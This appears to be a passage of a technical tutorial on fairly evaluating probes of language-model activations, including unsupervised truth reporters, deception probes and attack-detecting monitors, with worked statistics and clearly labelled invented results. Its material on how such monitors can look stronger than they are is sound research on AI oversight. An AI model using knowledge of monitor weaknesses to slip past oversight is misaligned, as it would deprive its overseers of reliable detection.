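Choosing the sign on test labels makes poor reporters look better than they are. With 400 test questions, a reporter that guesses at random averages 52%, because the researcher always reports the better of two scores. Also choosing the best of 32 layers whose reporters all guess raises this to about 56%, if the layers are independent. The problem is worse when a reporter moves to a new dataset. If it gets 20% of the new answers right, choosing the sign again turns this into 80% and hides the reversal. Researchers should set the sign once and keep it for every test set.

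#### The same loss tuned in two ways

Fry and colleagues show how much labels can contribute through a single loss weight. Let D be the average squared value of w·(x⁺ − x⁻), and M the average squared value of w·(x⁺ + x⁻). Their loss is

λM − (1 − λ)D,

with w fixed at length 1. This λ has nothing to do with the penalty strength in earlier sections. A small λ favours directions that push the two halves of a pair far apart, while a large λ favours directions along which their sum stays close to zero. On centred data, this is VINC with γ = 1 and α = 1 − 2λ, so λ = 0 gives the top principal component of the differences. Values above ½ make α negative, which EleutherAI didn't allow.

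They tuned λ twice for each of five datasets and four sets of activations. One search, which needs no labels, looked for the λ whose direction was most similar to those of 20 CCS probes. The other looked for the highest accuracy on 600 labelled training questions. It tried 11 values of λ with three seeds each, then another 11 around the best one. Average test accuracy was 71.8% when they tuned for similarity and 75.6% when they tuned for accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS.

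Two of the 20 comparisons account for 78% of the total gain. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, accuracy with UnifiedQA's encoder rose from 52% to 78%. On AG News, a set of news articles, accuracy with DeBERTa rose from 50% to 82.5%. In both cases the labelled search had picked λ = 0, which gives the principal component, and a principal component fitted without labels scored the same. The principal component was not always best. On Amazon reviews with UnifiedQA's decoder, it scored 77%, while the tuned loss scored 94.5%. The labels were mainly useful for choosing which kind of direction to use on each dataset.

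Using labels to choose among 22 values of λ provides some supervision, but it can pass on at most 4.5 bits of information (log₂ 22), far less than fitting a thousand or more weights to labels. A reporter tuned this way is therefore less likely to copy human mistakes in detail. But those few bits can determine whether the reporter finds truth or something else, and they come from questions that people were able to label. Nobody can check directly whether the same λ is right for questions that people can't label. Fry and colleagues acknowledge that their method currently needs labels, and suggest finding a λ that transfers between datasets.

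The labels could instead have been used to train a probe. Supervised probes with the same structure as CCS scored 86.7% on average in this study. For someone who has 600 labels and only wants a good detector for similar questions, training on them is the better choice.

#### Choosing without labels

Choosing the layer by unsupervised loss instead, as Burns and colleagues did when deciding between encoder and decoder activations, may fail for the reasons above. On BoolQ, Fry and colleagues found that CCS gave more confident answers on the encoder of their UnifiedQA model than on the decoder, but accuracy was 52% on the encoder and 98% on the decoder. Comparing losses across layers also requires scaling the activations first, because larger activations make it easier for a probe to reach confident answers.

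Another option is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, note that it remains unclear how stable CCS is under rephrasing. They apply it to pairs of opposing statements, one harmful and one safe, each followed by "Yes" or "No". Their contradiction index is the product of the two "Yes" probabilities plus the product of the two "No" probabilities. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and each "No" probability is 1 minus the "Yes", the index is 0.20. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the reporter accepts both statements and the index is 0.77.

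As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replace the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A reporter that depends on meaning should then no longer score the two statements as opposites. Checks like these can rule out bad reporters without truth labels, but a reporter that tracks any feature that reverses under negation would pass them too.

If neither option seems reliable, the researcher can choose the layer using a related task that has labels and keep it fixed for the new task. The write-up should still report that those labels were used.

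### Baselines for reporters

A probe with 71% accuracy may do no better than a random direction, even though it is well above chance. Roger found that probes with random, untrained weights averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. Choosing the sign with labels guarantees at least 50%, and truth can affect so many directions in the activations that a random one picks up part of it. Burns agreed that future work should use this baseline. He also made the fair point that, on those datasets, going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate by a factor of five.

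The next table compares average accuracies in two studies. They used different models and datasets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Probe | Burns and colleagues | Fry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Not measured | 63.9% |
| Top principal component of the differences | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 86.7% |

In the second column, CCS is 21 points above chance but only 7 points above a random direction. On GPT-Neo, the weakest model in that study, CCS scored 55.1% and random directions scored 56.0%, so training gave no improvement over random directions.

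The random directions must go through the same steps as the reporter, including normalisation, scoring by pairs and the choice of sign. Testing fifty of them takes seconds and shows the range of scores that chance alone produces.

The principal component has no loss to tune and no restarts, so a more elaborate reporter should beat it to be worth using. Whether it does can depend on the token position, so testing only one position can mislead. Schouten and Bloem found that on the answer token, the principal component was within about a point of CCS for the five easiest datasets. On the full stop, it fell to between 51% and 56% on three of them, while CCS stayed above 90%.

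Logistic regression is useful mainly as a reference point. If it can't separate true from false at a layer, a linear reporter is unlikely to do so either. If it scores 95% and the reporter scores 55%, the activations contain the information, but training on the unsupervised objective failed to find it. Comparing the reporter with a second logistic regression, trained only on the labels used to choose the reporter's sign, layer and weights, shows whether the unlabelled pairs added anything.

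Later comparisons have mostly favoured other methods. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight ways of building a linear probe on 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, about 1,500 probes. Supervised methods appeared to transfer slightly better to new datasets, and the best probe was a difference of means. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) found that CCS and a supervised method both failed to generalise in very basic ways.

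In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, CCS scored 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca. The paper's own unsupervised method scored 77%, 91% and 68%. The CCS figures are for the best layer and sign, which should have raised its scores, so they are convincing evidence that CCS performed worse than the paper's method.

### A protocol for the running example

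For the 2,000 questions in the running example, a sweep could go as follows.

1. Split by question into the usual 1,200 / 400 / 400, keeping both halves of each pair and all its paraphrases in the same set. Compute the averages for normalisation on the training pairs.
2. Before fitting anything, write down the rules for choosing the layer, the decay and the sign, and how many labels each rule may use.
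3. At each of the 32 layers, train CCS from ten starting points and keep the run with the lowest training loss. This takes 320 fits for each decay value. Fit the principal component at every layer too.
4. Compute the loss of the kept runs on the validation pairs, without labels. Rule out any layer where it is above 0.2, and choose the layer and decay with the lowest loss among the rest.
5. At that layer, train from 20 more starting points. Together with the first ten, this gives three batches of ten, and keeping the lowest-loss run from each shows how much the whole procedure varies. Compare the three by how often they give the same answers, since two different directions can classify the questions almost identically.
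6. Set the sign with 15 labelled validation questions and don't change it again. If the labels split nearly evenly, the reporter may not be tracking truth at all.
7. Score the reporter from the first batch, all 30 restarts and the baselines on the test set. If the researcher then goes back to try another layer, the 400 test labels count as selection labels too.

The write-up could then read like this, with invented results: "We trained on 1,200 unlabelled pairs. We used no labels to choose the layer or decay, 15 to set the sign and 400 for the final test. The first batch's reporter scored 78%, and those from the other two batches scored 77% and 61%. The 30 restarts scored between 52% and 80%, with a median of 74%. Fifty random directions averaged 62%, and the principal component scored 75%. Logistic regression scored 88% with 1,200 labels and 64% with the 15 we used for the sign."

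## Comparing probe types fairly

In the invented write-up at the end of the previous section, a reporter scored 78% and the principal component scored 75% on the same 400 questions. The three-point difference may be luck, and the reporter had ten restarts at each of 32 layers to reach its score. Whether the reporter is the better method also depends on what "better" means.

A comparison of probe types can measure how well each does with unlimited tuning, how well each does after a stated amount of tuning, or how much a new type adds to the probes already in use. An attention probe may have the best single configuration but do worse than logistic regression when there is time for only two fits. A nearest-neighbour probe may do worse than both on average but still be worth keeping if it does much better on a few datasets and those datasets can be identified from validation scores.

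The highest validation score overstates how well a probe would perform with unlimited tuning, because of selection bias. The test score of the chosen configuration tends to understate it, because the search may have missed the best configuration. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that a lead over a baseline may not be real if the new method's estimate tends to be too high, but is much more convincing if the estimate tends to be too low. The test score is therefore safer evidence for a new method, provided the baseline's hyperparameters were also searched properly.

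The ranking also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues report test errors under two weightings that differ only in the weight given to missed attacks.

| Classifier | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| Windowed attention, highest window | 2.64% | 0.88% |
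| Attention | 3.53% | 0.94% |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best of these four in the first column and the worst in the second. The plain attention probe moves narrowly ahead of the AlphaEvolve design, even though it missed 92% of long attacks at its new threshold. Kramár and colleagues started with a weight of 1 and changed it once, because the initial value led to extremely high miss rates.

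### The expected best score after n trials

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan et al., 2019) compares methods after a given amount of tuning by plotting the expected validation score of the best configuration against the number of random trials. The calculation uses trials the researcher has already run.

Let F(v) be the probability that a randomly drawn configuration scores at most v. The best of n configurations scores at most v only if all n of them do. For independent draws, the probability of this is

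F(v)ⁿ.

Nobody knows F exactly, but the share of observed scores at or below v is an estimate of it. Sort the N observed scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. If there are no ties, the share at or below v_i is i/N, so the probability that the best of n draws equals v_i is (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

Σ v_i × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

Suppose five trials of a logistic regression have validation AUROCs of 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91. For one trial, each score has weight 1/5, so the expected best is the mean, 0.868. For two trials, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best is 0.890.

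Now suppose five trials of an attention probe score 0.60, 0.70, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93.

| Random trials | Logistic regression | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.872 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| 5 | 0.905 | 0.920 |

Logistic regression is the better choice for one or two trials, and an attention probe is better with more. Readers couldn't tell this from a paper that gave only the two top scores, 0.91 and 0.93.

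Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below ten trials, and the network did for larger budgets.

They also measured the tuning budget in hours, multiplying the number of trials by the average training time. On a related task, simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. Frozen representations from ELMo, an early language model, beat fine-tuned ones for budgets between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning was ahead at ten days. Time is often the fairer unit for probes as well. At the speeds assumed in the running example, three minutes is enough to train 90 logistic regressions but only nine attention probes.

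The formula requires independent random draws. A staged or evolutionary search violates this condition because earlier scores determine which configurations come next. With a complete grid, the researcher can instead calculate the expected best score among n configurations picked at random from it.

The curve also includes selection bias because it consists of validation scores. Replacing each validation score with the same configuration's test score, while keeping the weights the same, removes this bias. If the five logistic regressions had test AUROCs of 0.81, 0.84, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.89, the expected test score would be 0.862 after one trial and 0.889 after five, compared with expected validation scores of 0.868 and 0.905. Using test scores this way is safe as long as the researcher has already made every choice.

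### How many trials the curve needs

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once, so its estimates tend to be too low. In the example, it gives 0.905 for five trials, although the best of the five actual trials scored 0.91. Averaging the higher score over the ten distinct pairs of trials removes the bias and gives 0.895 for two trials instead of 0.890.

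*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) found that the unbiased estimator of expected validation performance varied more between samples and more often picked the worse of two models, and it recommends a biased estimator instead.

The number of trials matters far more than this choice. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two neural text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials. The samples led to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtook the other, and the curves did not show that the conclusion depended on the sample.

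Twenty-five random trials are too few to put a 95% upper confidence limit on the median best score of a six-trial search. With 95% confidence, the best of N random trials scores higher than at least a share 0.05^(1/N) of the search space. For N = 25 this share is 0.887, so up to 11% of the space could score higher than any configuration tried. The median best score from n trials is higher than a share 0.5^(1/n) of the space. For n = 6 this share is 0.891, so the median could be above all 25 observed scores. In general, the limit exists only for searches with up to a little under a quarter of the trials already run.

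Lourie and colleagues build on this kind of reasoning to draw confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once, and offer a software library, opda, that computes them. They tentatively suggest a rule for reading the bands, which applies when the pattern holds over a substantial part of the curve:

- The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve.
- It is fair if each band excludes the other's curve.
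- It is strong if the bands don't overlap.

In a comparison with 48 trials per model, 80% confidence bands gave strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every budget. Larger samples are easy to get with probes, since 200 logistic regressions take less than seven minutes in the running example.

### When equal trial counts are unfair

A comparison that gives each method the same number of trials can still be unfair, because the result also depends on the search ranges. Suppose the good learning rates for an attention probe span half a power of ten. If the search range covers two powers of ten, a quarter of random draws are good, and five trials have a 76% chance of including one. If the range covers five powers of ten, only a tenth of draws are good, and the chance falls to 41%.

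A well-placed narrow search range usually comes from earlier experiments, which hardly anyone counts as tuning, although they are. People who propose a new probe have often worked with it for months and know where to search, while the baseline tends to get a range copied from another paper.

Running only a few trials also puts methods with more settings at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues gave each probe type ten trials, which covered the penalty range of logistic regression well but only a small part of the MLP's search space. Their finding that logistic regression most often came first is therefore partly due to the small number of trials.

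A better approach is to tune every method, including the baseline, with the same procedure. Each method gets a wide initial range, the same rule for extending that range when the best value is at an edge, and the same total time. If a method's performance is still improving when the time runs out, its best performance is unknown.

Insufficient tuning of older methods has misled researchers before. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared newer language-model designs with LSTMs, an older type of network. When they controlled for hyperparameters, the LSTMs did better, contrary to published claims. Melis et al. also recommend identifying models that work well only in a narrow range of settings.

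In *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replicated three studies that trained language models to examine their linguistic behaviour. Modest hyperparameter changes within a practical range altered some of the qualitative conclusions and even reversed the ranking of models. Ning and colleagues warn that earlier results may partly reflect how the models were optimised. Training a language model involves many more choices than fitting a logistic regression, so comparisons between simple probes are probably less sensitive to hyperparameters. But the under-trained linear probe described earlier shows that these comparisons can go wrong in the same way.

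### What a new probe adds to the old ones

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders help someone who already has ordinary probes. To build their new probe, they pass activations through the autoencoder and keep the features whose average values differ most between the two classes of training texts. They then fit a logistic regression on these features, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.

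The test used 113 datasets. The ordinary probes were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and MLPs.

1. Try ten settings for each of the five ordinary methods and keep the best by validation AUROC.
2. Choose the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
3. Add the sparse-autoencoder probes to the candidates and choose again, still by validation AUROC.
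4. Subtract the test AUROC in step 2 from that of the new choice.

They call this the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. It matches the situation of someone who must choose a probe without seeing the test data. If they had instead picked the best of many autoencoder probes by test score, selection bias alone could have made autoencoders look useful.

With up to 1,024 training examples and activations from Gemma-2-9B, the procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test with 20 training-set sizes and 19 ratios of positives to negatives, and found no meaningful improvement at any of them, although the procedure chose autoencoder probes on up to 40 datasets. It chose them especially often on the smallest training sets, because most methods tied with perfect validation scores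 and the code broke ties in favour of autoencoders. The team also compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression for training data with wrong labels and for eight datasets with a shifted test distribution, and logistic regression did better on average. The results for standard conditions, small training sets, imbalanced classes and wrong labels also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

One objection is that this test is biased against autoencoder probes, because it adds several of them at once and every extra candidate is another chance for a lucky validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this objection, but report that the best autoencoder probe still did worse than the best baseline when they compared the two directly on test data.

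An 80/20 split of 1,024 texts leaves about 205 for validation. At an AUROC of 0.90, with errors that correlate at 0.9, the difference between two probes has a standard error of about 0.010. A new probe that is truly 0.005 worse would still score higher on validation 31% of the time, so adding it would lower the expected test AUROC by about 0.0015. The direct comparison resolves the objection for average performance, but it doesn't show whether autoencoders help on a few particular datasets.

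The average can hide that kind of benefit. If the 14 changed choices had each raised the test AUROC by 0.02, the average over 113 datasets would have risen by only 0.0025. It therefore helps to report the differences on the datasets where the choice changed, as well as the overall average. Adding dummy candidates, such as logistic regressions on random subsets of the activation's dimensions, would show how much the test AUROC drops just from choosing among more candidates.

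#### How a weak baseline changes the result

Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Their autoencoder probes used the maximum of each feature over all tokens, and their baseline used the maximum of each activation dimension. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum of each activation dimension works poorly.

To see how much this matters, Kantamneni and colleagues counted how often autoencoder probes won in three comparisons.

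| Autoencoder probe | Baseline | Autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, by validation | Last token or attention, by validation | 8.7% |

In the second comparison, only the autoencoder probe could use the whole text. Once the baseline could too, more than half of the autoencoder probe's wins disappeared. The paper describes 60 datasets for this experiment, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they may come from a smaller set. The comparison involves few wins either way, but it still illustrates well Kantamneni and colleagues' main advice to put as much effort into the baseline as into the new method.

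### Comparing the best of 100 seeds

For probes whose results depend on the seed, Kramár and colleagues estimate how often architecture A would have a lower test loss than architecture B if someone trained 100 seeds of each and kept each architecture's seed with the lowest validation loss. Repeating all that training thousands of times would take too much compute, so they use a bootstrap, which resamples the seeds they already have.

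1. Draw 100 of A's trained seeds at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss and note its test loss.
3. Do the same for B and compare the two test losses.
4. Repeat many times and count how often A wins.

Their selected probe, windowed attention with the highest window, beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of resamples. It beat the final AlphaEvolve design in only 51%, so the ranking of those two is unresolved. The version that uses the highest token, whose results vary more between seeds, beat plain attention in just over 91% of resamples. All three beat the linear probes in at least 99.9% of resamples, although the linear probes were probably under-trained.

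These percentages depend on only a few seeds, as the formula for the expected best score shows. With N and n both equal to 100, the seed with the lowest validation loss is selected in 63% of the draws, the next one in 23% and the third in 9%, so three seeds per architecture account for 95% of the results. Kramár and colleagues note in their appendix on error bars that a standard bootstrap keeps selecting the same seed. For the error bars in their main cost comparison, they instead fit a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses and draw new pairs from it 20,000 times.

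Smoothing doesn't account for the sources of uncertainty that the procedure leaves out. According to the appendix, the probes' intervals cover only the choice of seed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's interval covers only the limited number of test texts. The intervals therefore reflect different sources of uncertainty, even though they appear in the same chart. Every resample for the probes uses the same training, validation and test texts. The AlphaEvolve design also comes from a single search, and another search might have produced a better or worse one.

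Kramár and colleagues argue that, given the size of their test sets, choosing a seed adds more uncertainty than the test texts do. That may be true for the overall error, but some groups of test texts are small. The false alarm rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the group had only 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's rate of 11.48% is seven false alarms and the AlphaEvolve design's 6.56% is four, and a different set of 61 conversations could easily reverse their order.

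The bootstrap can also resample the test texts, as in the section on seeds, using the same sample for both architectures. Resampling the validation texts too, and recomputing the thresholds and losses each time, shows how much the choice of seed depends on the validation set.

### Paired tests on the same texts

The formula used earlier to compare two layers also applies to two types of probe that score the same test texts. In the running example, at AUROCs near 0.90 and with errors that correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is

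0.016 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.007.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so gaps below about 0.014 can't be distinguished from zero when both probes are scored on the same test set. With different test sets, the threshold would be about 0.045. Checking whether the two probes' separate error bars overlap is a poor test because it ignores the shared test set.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and probes that read different layers or tokens may agree less. At a correlation of 0.5, gaps of up to 0.03 would be unresolved. A method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 estimates the standard error directly from the scores. For each positive text, calculate the share of negatives that it outscores under probe A, and subtract the same share under probe B. For each negative text, take the share of positives that outscore it under A and again subtract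 the share under B. With P positives and N negatives, the standard error of the difference in AUROC is

√(variance over positives / P + variance over negatives / N).

If both sets of differences have a standard deviation of 0.07, the standard error is √(0.0049/200 + 0.0049/200) = 0.007. A paired bootstrap also estimates the standard error, and it works for any metric. It repeatedly resamples the test texts, computes both probes' scores on each resample, and records the difference.

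Only the texts on which two probes disagree affect the difference in their accuracy, or in their recall at a fixed threshold. The reporter at the start of this section answered 312 of 400 questions correctly, and the principal component answered 300. Suppose the reporter alone was right on 40 questions and the principal component alone was right on 28. If the two were equally good, each of these 68 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The three-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the reporter is better.

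These tests compare two particular trained probes. To compare methods, the researcher also has to include the variation between seeds. If an attention probe has a seed standard deviation of 0.005 and the logistic regression has none, the standard error with one seed rises from 0.007 to √(0.007² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.009. Averaging the attention probe's AUROC over ten seeds brings the standard error back to about 0.007.

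At a correlation of 0.9, the test set would need about 3,100 texts for a gap of 0.005 to equal two standard errors, and about 6,400 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. With 400 texts, it makes more sense to choose between nearly equal probes based on compute or simplicity.

### Many datasets and many comparisons

Testing on many datasets shows whether one probe's lead holds beyond a single dataset. The dataset is then the natural unit of comparison, and the uncertainty should reflect how much the per-dataset difference between the two probes varies. A probe that wins by 0.01 on 90 of 113 datasets has a stronger case than one that wins by 0.10 on ten and ties elsewhere, although their average leads are about the same.

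The 113 datasets in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection may provide much less independent evidence than 113 unrelated datasets would. Two earlier papers supplied 53 of them, and 21 of those 53 are named after two-word phrases such as "living room" and "credit card". A probe type that works well on one of the phrase datasets probably works well on most of them. Averaging results within each family of similar datasets, then resampling whole families, prevents one kind of task from dominating the result.

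Small differences in how results are summarized can also change which method ranks first. In their text, Kramár and colleagues rank the AlphaEvolve designs first on their public datasets, with the attention probe just behind. Their table of results by dataset has the attention probe first, with a median AUROC of 0.9834 against 0.9833, a gap too small to justify choosing one probe over the other.

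Comparing two methods on each dataset separately can produce false winners. If the methods were equally good everywhere, 113 tests at the 5% level would still produce between five and six significant differences on average. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a few datasets on which autoencoder probes did notably better with Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher should test the same probes on new texts from those datasets before treating such outliers as discoveries.

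Comparing many probe types on one dataset also raises the chance of a false positive. Five types make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. In the running example, this raises the smallest significant gap from 0.014 to 0.020. Comparing four new types with a baseline chosen in advance takes only four tests, which lowers that threshold to 0.018.

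Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. For a long list of datasets, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is often more useful because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, rather than the chance of getting any.

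### Why folds aren't independent samples

Cross-validation gives several scores for each method, but these scores are not independent because the training sets overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their texts. If the sample happens to give one method an advantage, that method will have the advantage in most folds.

Suppose logistic regression beats a difference-of-means probe by 0.003, 0.012, 0.001, 0.010 and 0.009 in five folds. The mean difference is 0.007 and the standard deviation is 0.0047. In an ordinary paired t-test, the standard error is 0.0047/√5 = 0.0021, so t = 3.3, which is above the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level.

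Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 for repeated random splits, which people also apply to cross-validation. It replaces the usual standard error with

standard deviation × √(1/K + test size / training size),

where K is the number of scores. For five folds, the test set is a quarter of the size of the training set, so the factor is √(0.2 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.45. This lowers t to 2.2, and the difference is no longer significant.

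The correction matters even more for repeated cross-validation. Ten repeats give 50 scores, and the corrected standard error is then 3.7 times the ordinary one. The correction is only approximate, so someone with 400 untouched test texts should use cross-validation for tuning and a paired test on those texts for the comparison.

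## What to record and report so that sweeps can be compared

The paired tests in the previous section need both probes' scores on the same texts, but a reader comparing two papers usually has only a summary figure and a description of the method from each. For example, McKenzie et al. and Bajwa and Poesio both trained attention probes to detect high-stakes situations and tested them on the same 2,984 conversations. McKenzie et al.'s probe had an AUROC of about 0.96, while Bajwa and Poesio's had 0.755.

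Something other than model size probably explains most of the gap, which is about 0.2. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that size explains it, since their model has 8 billion parameters and the other has 70 billion. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' results for the same probe on models of both sizes, 0.887 and 0.916, which differ by only 0.03. Those two figures seem to be averages over several datasets, so size could matter more on these conversations. The two probes also read different layers and tokens, and their training schedules differed. Readers can't tell from the two papers which of these differences mattered.

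### What has to match

| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact release and revision of the weights | The activations come from different networks |
| Prompt and chat template | All the text around each example | The same example produces different activations |
| Layer and extraction point | Numbering from 0 or 1, component, before or after normalisation | "Layer 12" refers to two different layers |
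| Numerical precision | For the model and for the saved activations | Scores shift slightly, and near-ties can change order |
| Token mask | Which tokens the probe reads | One probe reads the label from an instruction, or averages in template markers |
| Aggregation | Whether it combines scores or activations, with any window or temperature | Two different probes are both called "max" |
| Scaling | Method, and which texts supplied the averages | The same C gives a different penalty |
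| Data | Version, filters and the texts in each split | One study's training texts turn up in the other's test set |
| Metric | Formula, and how it combines datasets | Two different quantities have the same name |
| Threshold rule | Criterion, and the data used to apply it | Recall figures refer to different false positive rates |

People often overlook the chat template. Llama 3.1's template adds a date to the system message, 26 July 2024 by default. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date where it can, so activations extracted from the same texts on different days may differ. People also often add the beginning-of-text marker twice, once through the template and once through the tokeniser. Saving a hash (a short fingerprint) of each text's token numbers makes both problems easy to spot, because the hash changes if any token does.

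The numerical precision of the saved activations matters, as well as the model's. Many models use bfloat16, which has steps of 0.5 between 64 and 128. Float16 has steps of 0.0625 in that range but can't store anything above 65,504. If a probe input has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 across texts, rounding it to the nearest 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. This will rarely change an AUROC by much, but it could change which of two nearly tied layers scores higher.

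Even "AUROC on unfamiliar data" can mean either the average of the AUROCs on each dataset or the AUROC on all the examples combined. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on two datasets, AI Liar with 54 examples and Roleplaying with 742. Their logistic regression on the mean scored 0.974 on the first and 0.706 on the second. The average is 0.840, but the combined AUROC is 0.722 because most of the examples come from Roleplaying. The choice also changes how the probes rank, with a difference of means on the last token coming second of five on the combined data and fourth on the average.

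Recall at a 1% false positive rate has a similar problem on small datasets. One of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets has 86 medical dialogues, half of them low-stakes. One false alarm among the 43 low-stakes dialogues is a 2.3% false positive rate, so a 1% limit allows none. Bajwa and Poesio don't report this metric for datasets with fewer than 100 negatives, which is the better practice.

### The log for every run

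The sweep script should write one row for each fit as soon as it ends. The values below are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Layer 16, mean, C = 0.01, standardised |
| Split | Seed 3, with the name of the split file |
| Starting weights and batch order | One seed each; none for this probe |
| Validation score | AUROC 0.868 |
| Convergence | 212 iterations of a possible 1,000 |
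| Status | Finished, stopped early or failed, with any error message |
| Code | Version-control identifier and package versions |
| Time and hardware | 1.9 seconds, laptop processor |
| Scores | Name of the file with one score per text |

Failed runs belong in the log too. Suppose 12 of 60 random draws for an attention probe end in a numerical error, all at high learning rates. If the researcher deletes them and reports 48 trials, the search looks more efficient than it was. Someone who repeats it will need about 60 draws to get 48 usable ones.

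Bajwa and Poesio give each random step its own generator, so running the steps in a different order doesn't change the splits. They also avoid a problem with Python's built-in hash function, which by default gives the same string a different value in each new process. Folds assigned with that function would change on every run, even with every seed fixed. The simplest safeguard is to save a list of the texts in each split.

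Rerunning a sweep from a complete log may not reproduce every digit. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* notes that parallel threads on a graphics processor can add numbers in a random order, which changes the rounding, and that this kind of variation cannot be fully eliminated. A sensible write-up therefore includes how closely a rerun should match the original results. For example, Bajwa and Poesio expect AUROCs on other hardware to stay within their published intervals.

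### What scores for individual texts let a reader recompute

Scores for individual texts take almost no space. For the validation set in the running example, they need

1,056 fits × 400 texts × 4 bytes ≈ 1.7 MB.

Each score should be saved with the text's identifier, label, source and group (such as the original text it paraphrases). The score is best saved before the sigmoid is applied, because in 32-bit precision the sigmoid of any score above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and texts that the probe had ranked correctly become tied.

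With this file, a reader can calculate recall at a different false positive rate, weight misses and false alarms differently, or resample whole groups to get a confidence interval. They can also run a paired test against a new probe if it scored the same texts.

The file also lets a reader correct mistakes in the labels. In the toy example from the first section, suppose someone later finds that the negative text at 0.8 was really a positive. The AUROC would rise from 0.78 to 1, but nobody could work that out from the published AUROC alone.

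In the high-stakes comparison above, scores from both teams would show whether the weaker probe does worse on all kinds of conversations or only on some, such as long ones, which would narrow down the possible causes. Measuring how much either probe depends on its seed would still take more training runs.

### A results table for the running example

All the scores in this table are invented. The three methods share the same splits, metric and rule for extending a range.

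| | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | 32 layers, 3 aggregations | 32 layers, 3 aggregations, 11 values of C | 2 layers, random learning rates and decays |
| Configurations | 96 | 1,056 | 120 |
| Fits, including failures | 96 | 1,056 | 480 |
| Tuning time | Under a minute | 35 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Selection rule | Highest validation AUROC | Highest validation AUROC | Highest validation AUROC, averaged over seeds, in stages; then the best seed |
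| Validation AUROC | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Test AUROC of the selected run | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| 95% interval, resampling test texts | 0.847 to 0.915 | 0.871 to 0.933 | 0.881 to 0.941 |
| Median test AUROC of 20 runs (range) | 0.880 (0.876 to 0.884) | 0.899 (0.893 to 0.905) | 0.908 (0.899 to 0.917) |
| What changed between runs | Training subset | Training subset | Starting weights |

Because different things changed between runs, the ranges can't show which method is more stable.

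The attention probe leads the logistic regression by 0.009. With the paired standard error of 0.007 from the previous section, the interval for that lead runs from about −0.005 to 0.023, so the table doesn't show which probe is better. The attention probe also had far more tuning time, and its two layers came from the logistic-regression sweep, which adds another 35 minutes to that time. Dodge and colleagues note that unequal budgets matter mainly when the method with the larger budget wins, because the extra tuning may explain its lead.

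### What conference checklists ask for

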